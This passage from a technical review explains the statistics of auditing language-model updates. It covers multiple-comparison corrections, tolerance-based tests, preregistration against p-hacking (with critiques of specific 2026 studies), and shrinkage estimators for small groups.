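Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show why such checks are worth running. Their method looks for kinds of question that a model often gets wrong, and sets its threshold by comparing the real patterns with randomly shuffled ones. They tested it by shuffling the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 among the questions 50,000 times, so that no pattern could be real. With 41 candidate patterns, their method selected at least one in 23.0% of the shuffled datasets, compared with 4.6% for Benjamini-Hochberg, although both had a target of 10%. Part of the problem was that the method used only 100 shuffled patterns to set its threshold, and the rate fell to about 10% with 1,000.

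Requiring a pattern to reappear in held-out questions also reduced the two rates, to 8.5% and 1.4%. An auditor can do the same by checking each flagged pattern on new prompts.

### Searching overlapping groups

When groups overlap, the worst harm may fall on a combination that nobody thought to list. Cherian and Candès developed methods for searching many overlapping groups. For each group G, they define

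disparity(G) = average of a measure within G − a reference value.

For auditing an update, the measure could be the change in refusal on each prompt, scored +1 for a new refusal, −1 for a refusal that disappeared and 0 for no change. If the reference value is the average change, the disparity is how much more the update raised the refusal rate in G than overall.

To certify groups, the auditor draws new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates every group's disparity and records the largest error, after adjusting for group size. After many repeats, the 95th percentile of these errors sets the margin for every group. In large samples, all the resulting bounds hold simultaneously with 95% probability, so the auditor can check any group afterwards without further correction. The method also works for infinitely many groups if their definitions are simple enough, such as all possible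 age ranges.

The false-certificate rate can exceed its intended level in small samples. In one simulation with an intended rate of 10%, the actual rate was 14.5% with 100 observations, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600.

To flag groups, Cherian and Candès calculate a p-value for each and apply Benjamini-Hochberg. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the reference value is known and either the groups don't overlap or the measure takes only the values 0 and 1. An update's change on a prompt takes three values, so the proof doesn't cover an audit of the update if groups overlap. Cherian and Candès expect the method to work more widely, and in simulations with income data the share of false flags stayed well below the 10% target, even in two tasks that didn't meet the conditions. But Xie and colleagues found that Benjamini-Hochberg exceeded its target when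 they tested correlated user characteristics together in a regression and the effects were small. An auditor with overlapping groups should therefore check the actual error rate by swapping labels.

Cherian and Candès also applied their flagging method to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Earlier work had found that COMPAS wrongly labeled African-American defendants high-risk more often than white ones. They searched about 50 combinations of race, sex and age among 6,781 people for false-positive rates at least 5 points above average. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, and among African-American defendants it traced the disparity to the younger ones, which a search by race alone would have missed.

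If the auditor has no list of groups, Cherian and Candès suggest using half of the data to find candidates and the other half to test them. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automate a similar process for comparing two versions of a model. They sort prompts into topics, and for each topic one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes how the versions differ. Another model scores new answers against this description without being told which version wrote them, and the researchers use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to select which differences to keep. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another model's reasoning, the process confirmed differences in about 108 of 135 topics. An auditor would still need an interaction test to learn whether the model changed more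 in some topics than in others.

### Testing against a tolerance

Testing whether an effect is exactly zero can mislead in both directions. An auditor with enough prompts will flag a 0.2-point rise in refusals that no user would notice, while one with too few will pass a harmful update. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes issuing a certificate of fairness whenever a joint test finds no significant disparity. Under this rule, an update with a real disparity is more likely to get a certificate if the audit is small. In the eight-group example, such a test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the update fails. With half as many prompts and the same measured changes, the p-value would be about 0.35 and the update would get a certificate.

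Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. With a normal approximation, the test for a harmful change is

z = (d_g − tolerance) / SE_g,

and only large positive values count. They use a related method, empirical likelihood, which copes better with skewed data.

If the tolerance in the eight-group example is 3 points, z for group A is (9 − 3)/3 = 2, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023. This is above the first Holm threshold of 0.006, so the auditor can't claim that the update harmed A by more than the tolerance. The auditor could make that claim only for a tolerance of about 1.5 points or less. If the true rise is 9 points, the auditor would need about 560 prompts per group, instead of 200, for an 80% chance of showing that the rise exceeds 3 points.

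The auditor can also reverse the test to find groups whose harm is demonstrably below 3 points, and only H passes. At the 5% family-wise level, the audit therefore establishes excessive harm in no group, rules it out in one and leaves seven undecided. A report that listed only flagged groups would not show that those seven are undecided.

Tang and colleagues offer a strict test for formal findings and two more sensitive ones for screening. They prove that the strict test, used with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, controls the share of false flags in large samples if the groups don't overlap and the reference value is known. The screening tests have no such guarantee.

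They compared the tests in simulated audits with 26 groups and about 38 observations in each. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test raised a false flag in 5% of audits, and the two screening tests did so in 27% and 90%. When half the groups exceeded the tolerance by a quarter of a standard deviation, the strict test found 19% of them and the most sensitive screening test found 58%. On average, 4% of the strict test's flags and 16% of the screening test's flags were false. In the eight-group example, a quarter of a standard deviation is about 11 points, so with 38 prompts per group the strict test would usually miss even an excess that large.

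### Do corrections hide harm to small groups?

Critics of corrections can point to results like these, because a correction makes real harm harder to detect, especially in groups with little data, which are often minorities. The table shows the chance of detecting a true 9-point rise in refusals with a Bonferroni correction, assuming the same variability as in the eight-group example.

| Number of tests | Chance of detection with 200 prompts | With 50 prompts | Prompts needed for an 80% chance |
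|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 85% | 32% | 175 |
| 8 | 60% | 11% | 284 |
| 150 | 28% | 2% | 436 |

In an audit with 150 tests, correcting for multiple comparisons leaves a group with 50 prompts almost no chance of being flagged. But the small sample is the bigger problem, because the auditor would miss the harm two times in three even without correction. Correcting for 150 tests instead of one requires only 2.5 times as many prompts, and the auditor can usually write more.

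Some auditors can't collect more data. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) examines a content-moderation system that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items in an unidentified language and 4 of 46 in English. With so few items, the gap would have to be roughly 36 to 41 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Repantis and colleagues estimate that, in an audit of 160 questions, their method would confirm a real 10-point difference only 3.3% of the time. In both cases, failing to detect a difference is almost no evidence of equal treatment.

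Dropping the correction would also carry risks for minorities. A developer who acts on a false alarm might loosen refusals that were working in one language, or assign its few Yoruba reviewers to a problem that doesn't exist.

A better remedy is to prioritize particular groups before seeing the data. The family-wise guarantee still holds if the auditor divides the 5% unequally. If the auditor in the 150-test audit reserves half of the 5% for one community with 50 prompts, the chance of detecting a 9-point harm there rises from 2% to 23%, while for a group with 200 prompts it falls from 28% to 22%. Shrinkage estimators, which also use data from the other groups to estimate each group's effect, are an alternative to correction.

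## Two preregistered studies: testing the next model, and one safety instruction in sixteen languages

A correction for multiple comparisons works only if the auditor counts every comparison. Suppose an auditor tries several prompt wordings, two judge models and three ways of grouping dialects, then reports the one combination that shows clear harm. A Holm correction over the reported groups doesn't account for the combinations the auditor tried and dropped, even though each one added another chance of a false alarm, just as each extra group does. Researchers call this p-hacking, and it can happen without any intent to deceive.

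The usual remedy is preregistration. Before collecting data, researchers post a time-stamped public record of their hypotheses, groups, measures and analysis, so readers can see what changed later. This safeguard works in medical trials because nobody can know the patients' outcomes in advance.

An auditor of a released model can run the whole analysis in private for a few dollars, register the version that worked, and run it again. The time stamp would be genuine, but the auditor would already know the result. Even an honest auditor has usually seen some of the model's answers while writing the prompts.

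### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way around this. Researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it along with a rule defining which future models are eligible. They run the registered procedure, unchanged, on the first eligible model released. Because that model isn't out when they register, nobody outside its developer can tune prompts against it beforehand.

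Their template follows the eight fields of AsPredicted, a registration website:

| Field | What a study of language models should state |
|---|---|
| Data collected yet? | No, because the model for the main test is not yet released |
| Hypothesis | The expected effect and its direction, which models are eligible, and how to choose among them |
| Dependent variable | The exact formula, what counts as a valid answer, and any cleaning of answers |
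| Conditions | The full prompts, the sampling settings, and whether the model sees items singly or in batches |
| Analyses | The statistical tests and how the researchers will interpret them |
| Exclusions | How to handle invalid answers, and how many of them would disqualify a model |
| Sample size | The number of items, and the dataset and version they come from |
| Other | Follow-up models, and what to do if a developer withdraws a model or launches a new family |

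The eligibility rule is the hardest part to write because it must be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies, even though developers keep renaming and retiring their models. Thomas and colleagues suggest fixed criteria such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. With four providers eligible, a researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10 days for a qualifying release.

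### Did manipulated findings carry over?

The researchers tested the protocol on two tasks in which any finding would be false. In the first, models judged whether 100 peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews date from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share is presumably zero. In the second, models read pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time.

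The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings (configurations) on up to 20 models, with some prompts slanted toward the false finding. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model released.

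Manipulated findings failed to carry over in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had succeeded on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. With seven cases, the 95% confidence interval for this failure rate is about 49% to 97%.

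These figures overstate what the protocol achieved in the diary task, because the 53% threshold is easy to cross by chance. A model that chose at random in each of 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts. A lucky result would therefore fail to recur about 69% of the time even without the protocol, which is close to the 73% the researchers observed.

We can check this against their published results by counting how often a configuration that failed on one model succeeded on the next.

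| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Valid results that crossed the threshold | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| Next model crossed it, after a success | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Next model crossed it, after a failure | 16 of 163 (10%) | 31 of 129 (24%) |

In the diary task, success on one model barely predicted success on the next, as we would expect if most successes were luck. In the review task, success on the next model was more likely after a success, so some configurations probably did bias the models, but the protocol often stopped those configurations anyway.

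The role of luck is especially clear in two of the diary configurations. Both used the same prompt at a temperature of zero, where a model should always choose its most probable next token, and they differed only in top-p, a setting that normally has no effect at that temperature. Yet none of the 5 successes with one configuration carried over, while 5 of the 7 successes with the other did.

Thomas and colleagues explain that they chose a threshold of 53% so that they could detect small manipulations. With 100 pairs, a result must reach 59% to be significant in a one-sided test, and only 2 of the 184 diary results were that high, so a stricter threshold would have left little to study. But they didn't test whether a manipulated configuration would also have failed on the same model with 100 new diaries. If it had failed as often as on the new model, the protection would come from the fresh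 data and not from the change of model.

Committing in advance would matter even if these percentages were different. On 15 of the 18 models with usable answers, at least one of the 11 configurations crossed the diary threshold. A researcher who was free to search would nearly always have found something to report, while one who had committed to a single configuration usually would not. The researchers also created real effects by resampling the diaries, and testing the next model detected them about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model. The protocol therefore seems to lose little statistical power.

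It does have gaps. A researcher could secretly register many configurations and publish the one that worked. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and the Open Science Framework (OSF), another registry, makes every registration public after a delay, but neither measure fully prevents this. A developer also has its next model before anyone else does, so it would have to register an audit of its own update before training that update.

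The two test tasks used the model only as a measuring instrument, so any good model would do, whereas an audit measures the model itself. If an auditor suspects that last month's update raised false refusals in Hausa, running the registered test on next month's update shows whether the new update raises them, but not whether the old one did. To test the old update, the auditor should register the analysis and run it on that update with new prompts, preferably written by someone else after the registration.

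### A safety instruction in English and Japanese

Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, reports that a safety instruction worked in English and backfired in Japanese. The instruction, about 200 tokens in the prompt, told the model to refuse harmful requests and resist group pressure. Because the study changed the prompt rather than fine-tuning the model, its results are only indirect evidence about alignment updates. But it covers 16 languages and used preregistration, and it illustrates what preregistration can and can't protect.

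In each run, ten copies of Llama 3.3 70B played different people in a scenario of group coercion lasting 15 turns. In the first study, Fukui gave the instruction to none, two, five, eight or all ten of them, and ran each condition 15 times in each language. The main outcome was a "collective pathology" index:

index = z(private thoughts) + z(inappropriate content) − z(protective statements),

where z is the number of standard deviations above average. A program counted each component by searching for keywords, or for brackets and asterisks in the case of private thoughts.

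In English, the index fell from +1.27 when no agent had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did, an effect of −1.84 standard deviations after a small correction for sample size. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to +1.00, an effect of +0.77 (p = .038).

The two changes are more than four standard errors apart, so the instruction very probably affected the index differently in the two languages. The evidence that it made things worse in Japanese, which a qualitative interaction requires, is much weaker, because the Japanese rise is only about two standard errors from zero.

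The abstract describes "four preregistered studies", but the methods section says that this first study was exploratory. A small pilot had suggested four hypotheses, and the main experiment confirmed none of them. The reversal was unexpected and was found among several outcome measures, with a p-value of .038, so it is a good reason to repeat the experiment but too weak to rely on.

Later studies did repeat it. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, of instructing all ten agents. Most standard errors are about 0.4 to 0.5.

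| Study | Model | Runs per condition | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | −1.84 | +0.77 |
| Third | Llama 3.3 70B | 15 | −2.72 | +0.53 |
| Fourth | GPT-4o mini | 10 | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Fourth | Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The English benefit appeared every time, although it was not significant for Qwen. The Japanese effect was positive again for Llama, but smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero. It was slightly negative for the other two models. Fukui concludes that the reversal is specific to Llama.

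That conclusion needs an interaction test, as does the claim that preference training widens the gap between dialects. The Japanese effects for Llama and GPT-4o mini differ by 1.27 (about 2.1 standard errors), and those for Llama and Qwen differ by 0.92 (about 1.5 standard errors). So the reversal did not hold across models, but the evidence that the models really differ is only modest.

The fourth study's registered plan included a check that the instruction was working, which required it to increase protective vocabulary by more than 20%. Both models passed in a small pilot but failed in both languages in the main experiment. If these models largely ignored the instruction in Japanese, we can learn little from them about what happens when a model follows it.

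The instruction was also always in English, even when the agents spoke Japanese. Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch might explain the result better than the paper's preferred explanation, which is based on Japanese culture or conversation. Translating the instruction into Japanese would have tested this, but none of the four studies did so.

### Sixteen languages, sorted by their results

The second study covered 16 languages in two stages. In the first stage, either none or all of the agents had the instruction. Fukui then split the languages into two groups, the eight where the index had gone up (Dutch, Italian, French, Japanese, Arabic, Thai, Chinese and Korean) and the eight where it had gone down (English, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Portuguese).

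Fukui registered the hypothesis that the two groups respond differently, along with the list of languages in each. The second stage added runs with three, five or seven instructed agents, for a total of 1,174 runs. Going from no instructed agents to all ten changed the index by −0.49 in the "down" group and +0.20 in the "up" group, a significant difference on the registered test (p = .0003).

Even at face value, this is not evidence that the instruction backfired in eight languages, because the slope of +0.20 was not significant and Fukui describes it as near zero. More seriously, the test reused the data that had defined the groups, since it covered all 1,174 runs, including those from the first stage. If we fit lines to the published averages for all five conditions, we get slopes of +0.20 and −0.49, exactly as reported.

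To see why this is circular, suppose the instruction has no effect on the index in any language. The measured effects will still differ by chance, and about half will be positive. If each has a standard error of s, the positive ones will average about +0.8s and the negative ones about −0.8s. Sorting by sign therefore creates a gap of

gap = 1.6 × s

between two groups of languages that don't differ at all.

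If the index varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, roughly as it did in Japanese without the instruction in the first study, then 15 runs per condition give

s = 2 × √(2/15) = 0.73,

and sorting alone produces a gap of about 1.2. The result is much the same if the instruction has the same small effect in every language instead of none.

The actual gap between the groups in the first stage was only 0.72. The runs in the second study were probably less variable than those in this example. The published interaction test implies a standard deviation of about 1.1, so s would be about 0.40 and sorting alone would produce a gap of about 0.64. Nearly all of the observed gap could therefore be an artifact. If an artifact of that size carried into the registered test, the result would usually be significant.

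Fukui also reports that the groups separated completely in the first stage, with a p-value below .001. The grouping made this almost inevitable, because it put every language with a positive effect in one group and every language with a negative effect in the other. If a researcher sorted 16 fair coins by whether they gave more heads or more tails, the same test would find the two groups significantly different.

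The second-stage runs are the only fair test of the grouping. The slopes fitted to those three conditions alone are about +0.27 and −0.25. They differ by 0.52, with a standard error of about 0.51, so the new data neither confirm the grouping nor rule it out. The standard error is large mainly because the conditions, with three, five and seven instructed agents, are so close together. Repeating the two extreme conditions in all 16 languages would have reduced it to about 0.20, with 480 runs instead of the 720 planned.

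Because the registration fixed the groups before the second stage, Fukui could not move a language from one group to the other after seeing the new results. But the flaw was in the registered plan itself, so following the plan did not remove it. An auditor who uses old data to form groups can avoid the problem by using only new data in the test.

### A hypothesis that passed with p = .064

Fukui also preregistered the hypothesis that the instruction would raise a second index, called "dissociation", more in languages from countries with high power distance scores, which measure how far people accept unequal authority. The criterion for success was a correlation above 0.3. The correlation was 0.474 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.79, p = .064), and Fukui reports the hypothesis as "supported by criterion".

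With only 16 languages, a correlation above 0.3 is easy to reach, since chance would produce one about 13% of the time if there were no relationship. The risk of a false positive was higher than that, because the hypothesis came from the first-stage data, which were then included in the test. In those data, Fukui had found a correlation of 0.563 for power distance and a weaker one for individualism, the trait originally used to choose the languages. The registration came 17 minutes before the second stage began.

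Fukui is open about the p-value and the timing, and later calls the result hypothesis-generating. That description is fair, but it's hard to reconcile with listing the hypothesis as supported. Authors can register a lenient criterion, so readers should check how easily a result could meet it by chance.

### Figures on different scales

The published effects for individual languages can't be compared with each other. Fukui defines each effect as the index with all agents instructed minus the index with none, and lists +0.77 for Japanese and −2.49 for English. But both figures come from the first study, where +0.77 is a standardized effect and −2.49 is an unstandardized difference. The second study's own averages give much smaller changes.

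| Language | Effect listed | Difference between the published averages |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | +1.87 | +0.19 |
| Italian | +1.52 | +0.01 |
| French | +1.23 | +0.44 |
| Japanese | +0.77 | +0.21 |
| Turkish | −1.64 | −0.27 |
| Russian | −1.83 | −0.69 |
| English | −2.49 | −1.03 |

The errors are probably in the list, not the averages, because the averages reproduce other statistics in the paper, including the size of the gap between the groups. The errors don't move any language to the other group, but they undermine the discussion, which treats Dutch, Italian and French as the strongest cases of backfire. The measured change in Italian was almost zero, so a slightly different set of runs could have put it in the other group.

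The abstract contains a similar mistake. It gives the interaction as 0.0684 on a scale from no instructed agents to all of them, but the published averages imply about 0.69 on that scale, ten times as much. Registering the hypotheses could not prevent such mistakes, but Fukui has published the code and data, which makes them easier to find.

### What the indexes measure

Preregistration also can't make a measure valid. Of the three components of Fukui's pathology index, only private thoughts clearly differed between the two groups of languages. The instruction reduced inappropriate content by about the same amount in both, 0.23 standard deviations in the "up" group and 0.20 in the "down" group. So the languages that supposedly backfired stood out because their agents wrote more asides in brackets or asterisks. Fukui interprets these asides as withdrawal from the group, but they might equally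 be a punctuation habit, and few people would call them a safety failure.

The dissociation index is harder to defend:

dissociation = z(private thoughts) + z(protective statements) − z(inappropriate content).

The "dissociation" index rose in 15 of the 16 languages, which Fukui presents as a nearly universal hidden drawback of alignment. But the index rises automatically when an instruction succeeds in producing more protective statements and less inappropriate content. In the "down" group, private thoughts decreased slightly, so the whole increase came from those two changes, which a safety instruction is meant to produce. Fukui preregistered the hypothesis that the index would rise, and the result was highly significant, but it may show little more than that the instruction worked.

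An auditor can guard against this by writing down, before registering, what each measure would do if the update worked perfectly. If a measure of harm would go up, the auditor needs a different measure.

### Reporting deviations

Fukui planned to use an older Qwen model in the fourth study, but the provider withdrew it. The first replacement failed the pilot check, so Fukui used a second. Fukui recorded both substitutions publicly before the main experiment, so readers can see that the choice of model didn't depend on the experiment's results.

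The third study is less clear. It tested whether telling agents to address each other by name would reduce the pathology index. All the main predictions about the index failed, and Fukui says so plainly. The sixth registered hypothesis was that agents with the extra instruction would have lower pathology scores than a comparison group, but the table of registered outcomes gives the sixth hypothesis as dissociation reaching its maximum, and marks it "supported". In the text, Fukui describes that result as one no registered hypothesis anticipated, so a reader who looked only at the table would mistake it for a successful prediction.

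Thomas and colleagues are careful to disclose a deviation from their registered plan, but they misjudge its effect. They used GPT 5.4, which was not on the registered list of pilot models, and say this has no bearing on the registered test. But all seven manipulated findings in that test came from GPT 5.4. If they had started from GPT 5.3, the latest model on the list, there would have been five manipulated findings, and none would have carried over. The conclusion would be the same, but the headline figure would have been five of five findings failing to carry over, instead of six of seven.

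In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give the fullest account of deviations from a registered plan. They used two models to examine five safety benchmarks, checking whether scores changed when they altered a question's meaning and stayed stable when they altered only its wording. They registered their plan on April 19, 2026, and amended it three days later. They list seven deviations, including dropping a third model, canceling a planned check by human reviewers, and replacing a faulty method for calculating confidence intervals. After registering, they found serious errors in their scoring, so they classed all later analyses as exploratory.

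One error shows why Li and colleagues were right to deviate from their registered plan. To score a test of toxic language, their program looked for two answer words among the model's 50 most probable tokens. Often neither word was there, and the program then gave the same default answer every time, so rewording the questions appeared to have no effect. They had introduced this error while fixing another one, and noticed it only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. If they had followed the registered plan with the faulty program, they would have published a meaningless result, and preregistration would have made it seem more credible.

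They recommend that every audit publish a record of the errors found along the way. For each error, it should give:

- an identifier and the type of error
- when and how the auditors found it
- which models and tests it affected
- what a reader would have seen in the results
- whether it was there from the start or came from a repair
- the fix, with a test that would catch the error again
- how much the main result changed
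- whether the error is fixed, disclosed but unfixed, or outside the audit's scope

The fourth and seventh items are the most useful to readers, because without them nobody can tell how wrong the earlier figure was.

Li and colleagues label none of their ten results as confirmed. None could have been, because two of their six requirements were still only proposals when they wrote the paper. Their registration is a file in their own code repository, which they withheld for anonymous review. The file's version number can prove what the plan contained, but a time stamp from a public registry would be stronger evidence of when they wrote it.

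Readers need to know whether a study was registered before its data were collected. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe the abilities of AI models, reports that its registration predates the preprint and that its analysis follows the plan except for deviations listed separately. Listing deviations is good practice. But a registration can predate a preprint and still come after the results, so an auditor should also give the dates of the first and last model queries.

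Readers can check whether a study deviated from its plan only if the published results include the test settings. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, compiled about 100,000 published evaluation results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the sampling temperature. Their reporting framework covers preregistration, but the public cards they built from it leave out decisions made before a test, because evaluators rarely publish those decisions. An auditor should therefore link to the registration in the report and, wherever the final analysis differs from the planned one, report both results together.

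## Small groups and shrinkage estimators

Preregistration stops an auditor from choosing a group after seeing the results, but a measurement on 50 prompts is still imprecise. The worst result in a table of many small groups probably overstates the harm, and it is the one readers look at first. Shrinkage estimators reduce this error by pulling each group's result toward the overall average, with a stronger pull for groups with less data.

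### Why extreme results exaggerate

A measured change is the true change plus a chance error. Groups with large positive errors are more likely to rank highest, so the top result tends to be too high and the bottom one too low. In the eight-group example, the true effects probably vary with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (derived below). In audits like that, the highest of the eight results would average 6.4 points above the overall average, and 2.8 of those points would be due to chance.

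Reporting only significant results has a similar effect. With a standard error of 3 points, a change must reach 5.9 points to be significant. If the true rise is 3 points, every significant rise will be at least about twice the true one. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and a result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. They point out that large estimates are more likely for subgroups than for the overall effect because the standard errors are larger.

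### Deriving the shrinkage estimate

Suppose the true effects vary around an overall average m with variance T², and the auditor measures group g's effect, d_g, with standard error s. A shrinkage estimate keeps only a share w of the group's deviation from the average:

shrunken effect = m + w × (d_g − m).

With w = 1 the result stays as it was, and with w = 0 every group gets the average. The expected squared error is

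w² × s² + (1 − w)² × T².

The first term is the chance error that remains, and the second is the real difference that shrinkage removes. Their sum is smallest when

w = T² / (T² + s²),

which is the between-group variance divided by the total variance.

The auditor can estimate T² from the table. The squared deviations of the eight results from their average of +1.5 add up to 142. Dividing by 7 gives a variance of 20.3. Chance accounts for 3² = 9 of this, which leaves 11.3 for real differences, so w = 11.3/20.3, or about 0.56. Group A's estimate becomes 1.5 + 0.56 × 7.5 = +5.7, and H's becomes −2.7. If we treat m and w as known, the new standard error is s × √w = 2.2, and the 95% interval is the estimate ± 4.4.

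| Group | Raw change (points) | Shrunken change | 95% interval | James-Stein estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9 | +5.7 | +1.3 to +10.1 | +6.6 |
| B | +5 | +3.4 | −0.9 to +7.8 | +3.9 |
| C | +3 | +2.3 | −2.1 to +6.7 | +2.5 |
| D | +2 | +1.8 | −2.6 to +6.2 | +1.8 |
| E | +1 | +1.2 | −3.2 to +5.6 | +1.2 |
| F | 0 | +0.7 | −3.7 to +5.1 | +0.5 |
| G | −2 | −0.4 | −4.8 to +3.9 | −0.9 |
| H | −6 | −2.7 | −7.1 to +1.7 | −3.6 |

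Shrinkage reduces the typical error from 3 points to 2.2, as much as using 80% more prompts would. A's refusals still very probably rose, but H's apparent gain is no longer clear.

The weight depends on how much data a group has. If A's +9 had come from 50 prompts, its standard error would be 6, its weight 0.24 and its estimate +3.3. With 800 prompts the estimate would be +7.8. Shrinkage makes little difference in large tests. In the RefusEU experiment, which had up to 1,400 answers per language, the 70B model's unsafe-answer rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training. Shrinkage would lower that estimate to about 19.4%.

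### Uncertainty about the weight

The last column of the table uses the James-Stein estimator, an older method with the weight

w = 1 − (k − 3) × s² / S,

where k is the number of groups and S is the sum of squared deviations, here 142. The weight derived above has the same form, with k − 1 in place of k − 3. It shrinks slightly too much on average, because it divides by a variance estimated from only a few groups, and James-Stein corrects for this. For the eight groups, its weight is 1 − 5 × 9/142, or about 0.68.

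If there are at least four groups and the standard errors are equal, the James-Stein estimates have a lower expected total squared error across all groups than the raw results, whatever the true effects are. The estimate for any one group may still be worse.

Both weights come from empirical Bayes, in which the auditor estimates the variation between groups from the data and then treats that estimate as exact. Eight groups are too few to estimate the variation precisely. A 95% confidence interval for the weight in this example runs from 0 to about 0.89, so A's estimate could be anywhere from +1.5 to +8.2. The method also fails when the results vary no more than chance predicts, because the estimated weight is then zero and the formula gives every group the same estimate with no uncertainty. With eight groups that truly don't differ, this would happen 57% of the time.

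A full Bayesian model, also called a hierarchical or multilevel model, avoids this by treating m and T as unknown too. It averages the results over all plausible values, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. If we start by treating all values of m and T as equally likely, the average weight is 0.57 and A's estimate is +5.8, almost the same as before, but the 95% interval widens to about +0.5 to +11.8. The probability that A's refusals truly rose is about 99%, and that H's truly fell about 81%.

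### Tests on benchmark subgroups

Small groups are common once an auditor combines traits. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 620 are women over 80 but only 6 are Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and race or ethnicity gives 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 people. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into "other".

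Herlihy and colleagues instead fit a regression that predicts each group's result from its traits, so the estimate for older Hispanic women draws on results for other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. The regression also has a term for each exact combination of traits, with a penalty that keeps these terms small unless the data support larger ones. On the diabetes data and a speech-recognition test, this method was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's result separately, especially for small groups.

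Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes on language models. They divided large question sets into 40 to more than 200 subgroups and drew small samples, then compared each estimate with the model's accuracy on the full data. Their method shrinks each subgroup's estimate toward a regression prediction instead of the overall average. Over 1,000 repeats per dataset, its mean squared error on multiple-choice questions was about 30% lower than that of the raw averages. The confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, slightly short of the intended 95%.

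The gain did not hold on one set of text-generation tasks, where most subgroups were already large. The squared error there was 60% higher than with raw averages, although both errors were tiny. These figures are also averages over subgroups, so they don't show the error for a single subgroup that differs from the rest.

### The group that is really harmed

In *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation*, Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 trials of a cancer drug, each with 1,000 patients and 25 overlapping subgroups. The drug worked in most subgroups but had no effect in one, which contained 30% of the patients. The researchers measured the drug's effect as the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two arms relapse or die. Zero means no effect, and negative values mean benefit.

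| | No shrinkage | Mildest shrinkage | Strongest shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-looking subgroup: typical error | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Worst-looking subgroup: intervals containing the truth | 81% | 91% | 89% |
| Failing subgroup: typical error | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Failing subgroup: average bias | 0.00 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| Failing subgroup: intervals containing the truth | 95% | 93% | 73% |
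| Trials in which the failing subgroup looked worst | 51% | 63% | 65% |

Shrinkage gave much better estimates for whichever subgroup looked worst, but worse estimates for the subgroup in which the drug truly failed. With a bias of −0.24, a useless drug appeared, on average, to cut the rate of relapse or death by about 21%.

The most serious objection to using shrinkage in an audit is that it can understate real harm to speakers of a small language. It pulls their result toward the average, and pulls hardest when the auditor has the fewest prompts. Suppose an update's true effect is to raise false refusals by 9 points in a language with 50 prompts, and the average and between-group variance are those of the eight-group example. The shrunken estimate would average only +3.3 points, and its 95% interval would contain the true value only about half the time.

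Shrinkage may also be worse than a correction at detecting such harm. The table adds shrinkage's detection rates to those given earlier for a true rise of 9 points.

| Method | 200 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 32% |
| Bonferroni correction for eight tests | 60% | 11% |
| Shrunken interval entirely above zero | 78% | 4% |

For the larger group, shrinkage detects more real harm than the correction does. For the smaller one it misses nearly everything.

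In the simulated trials, shrinkage picked out the failing subgroup more often. But that subgroup was fairly large, while others contained as few as 15% of the patients. Small subgroups often look worst by chance, and shrinkage pulls their estimates toward the overall average more than it does those of large subgroups. Shrinkage probably wouldn't have this advantage if the failing subgroup were among the smallest. When all groups are the same size, as in the eight-group example, simple shrinkage doesn't change their order.

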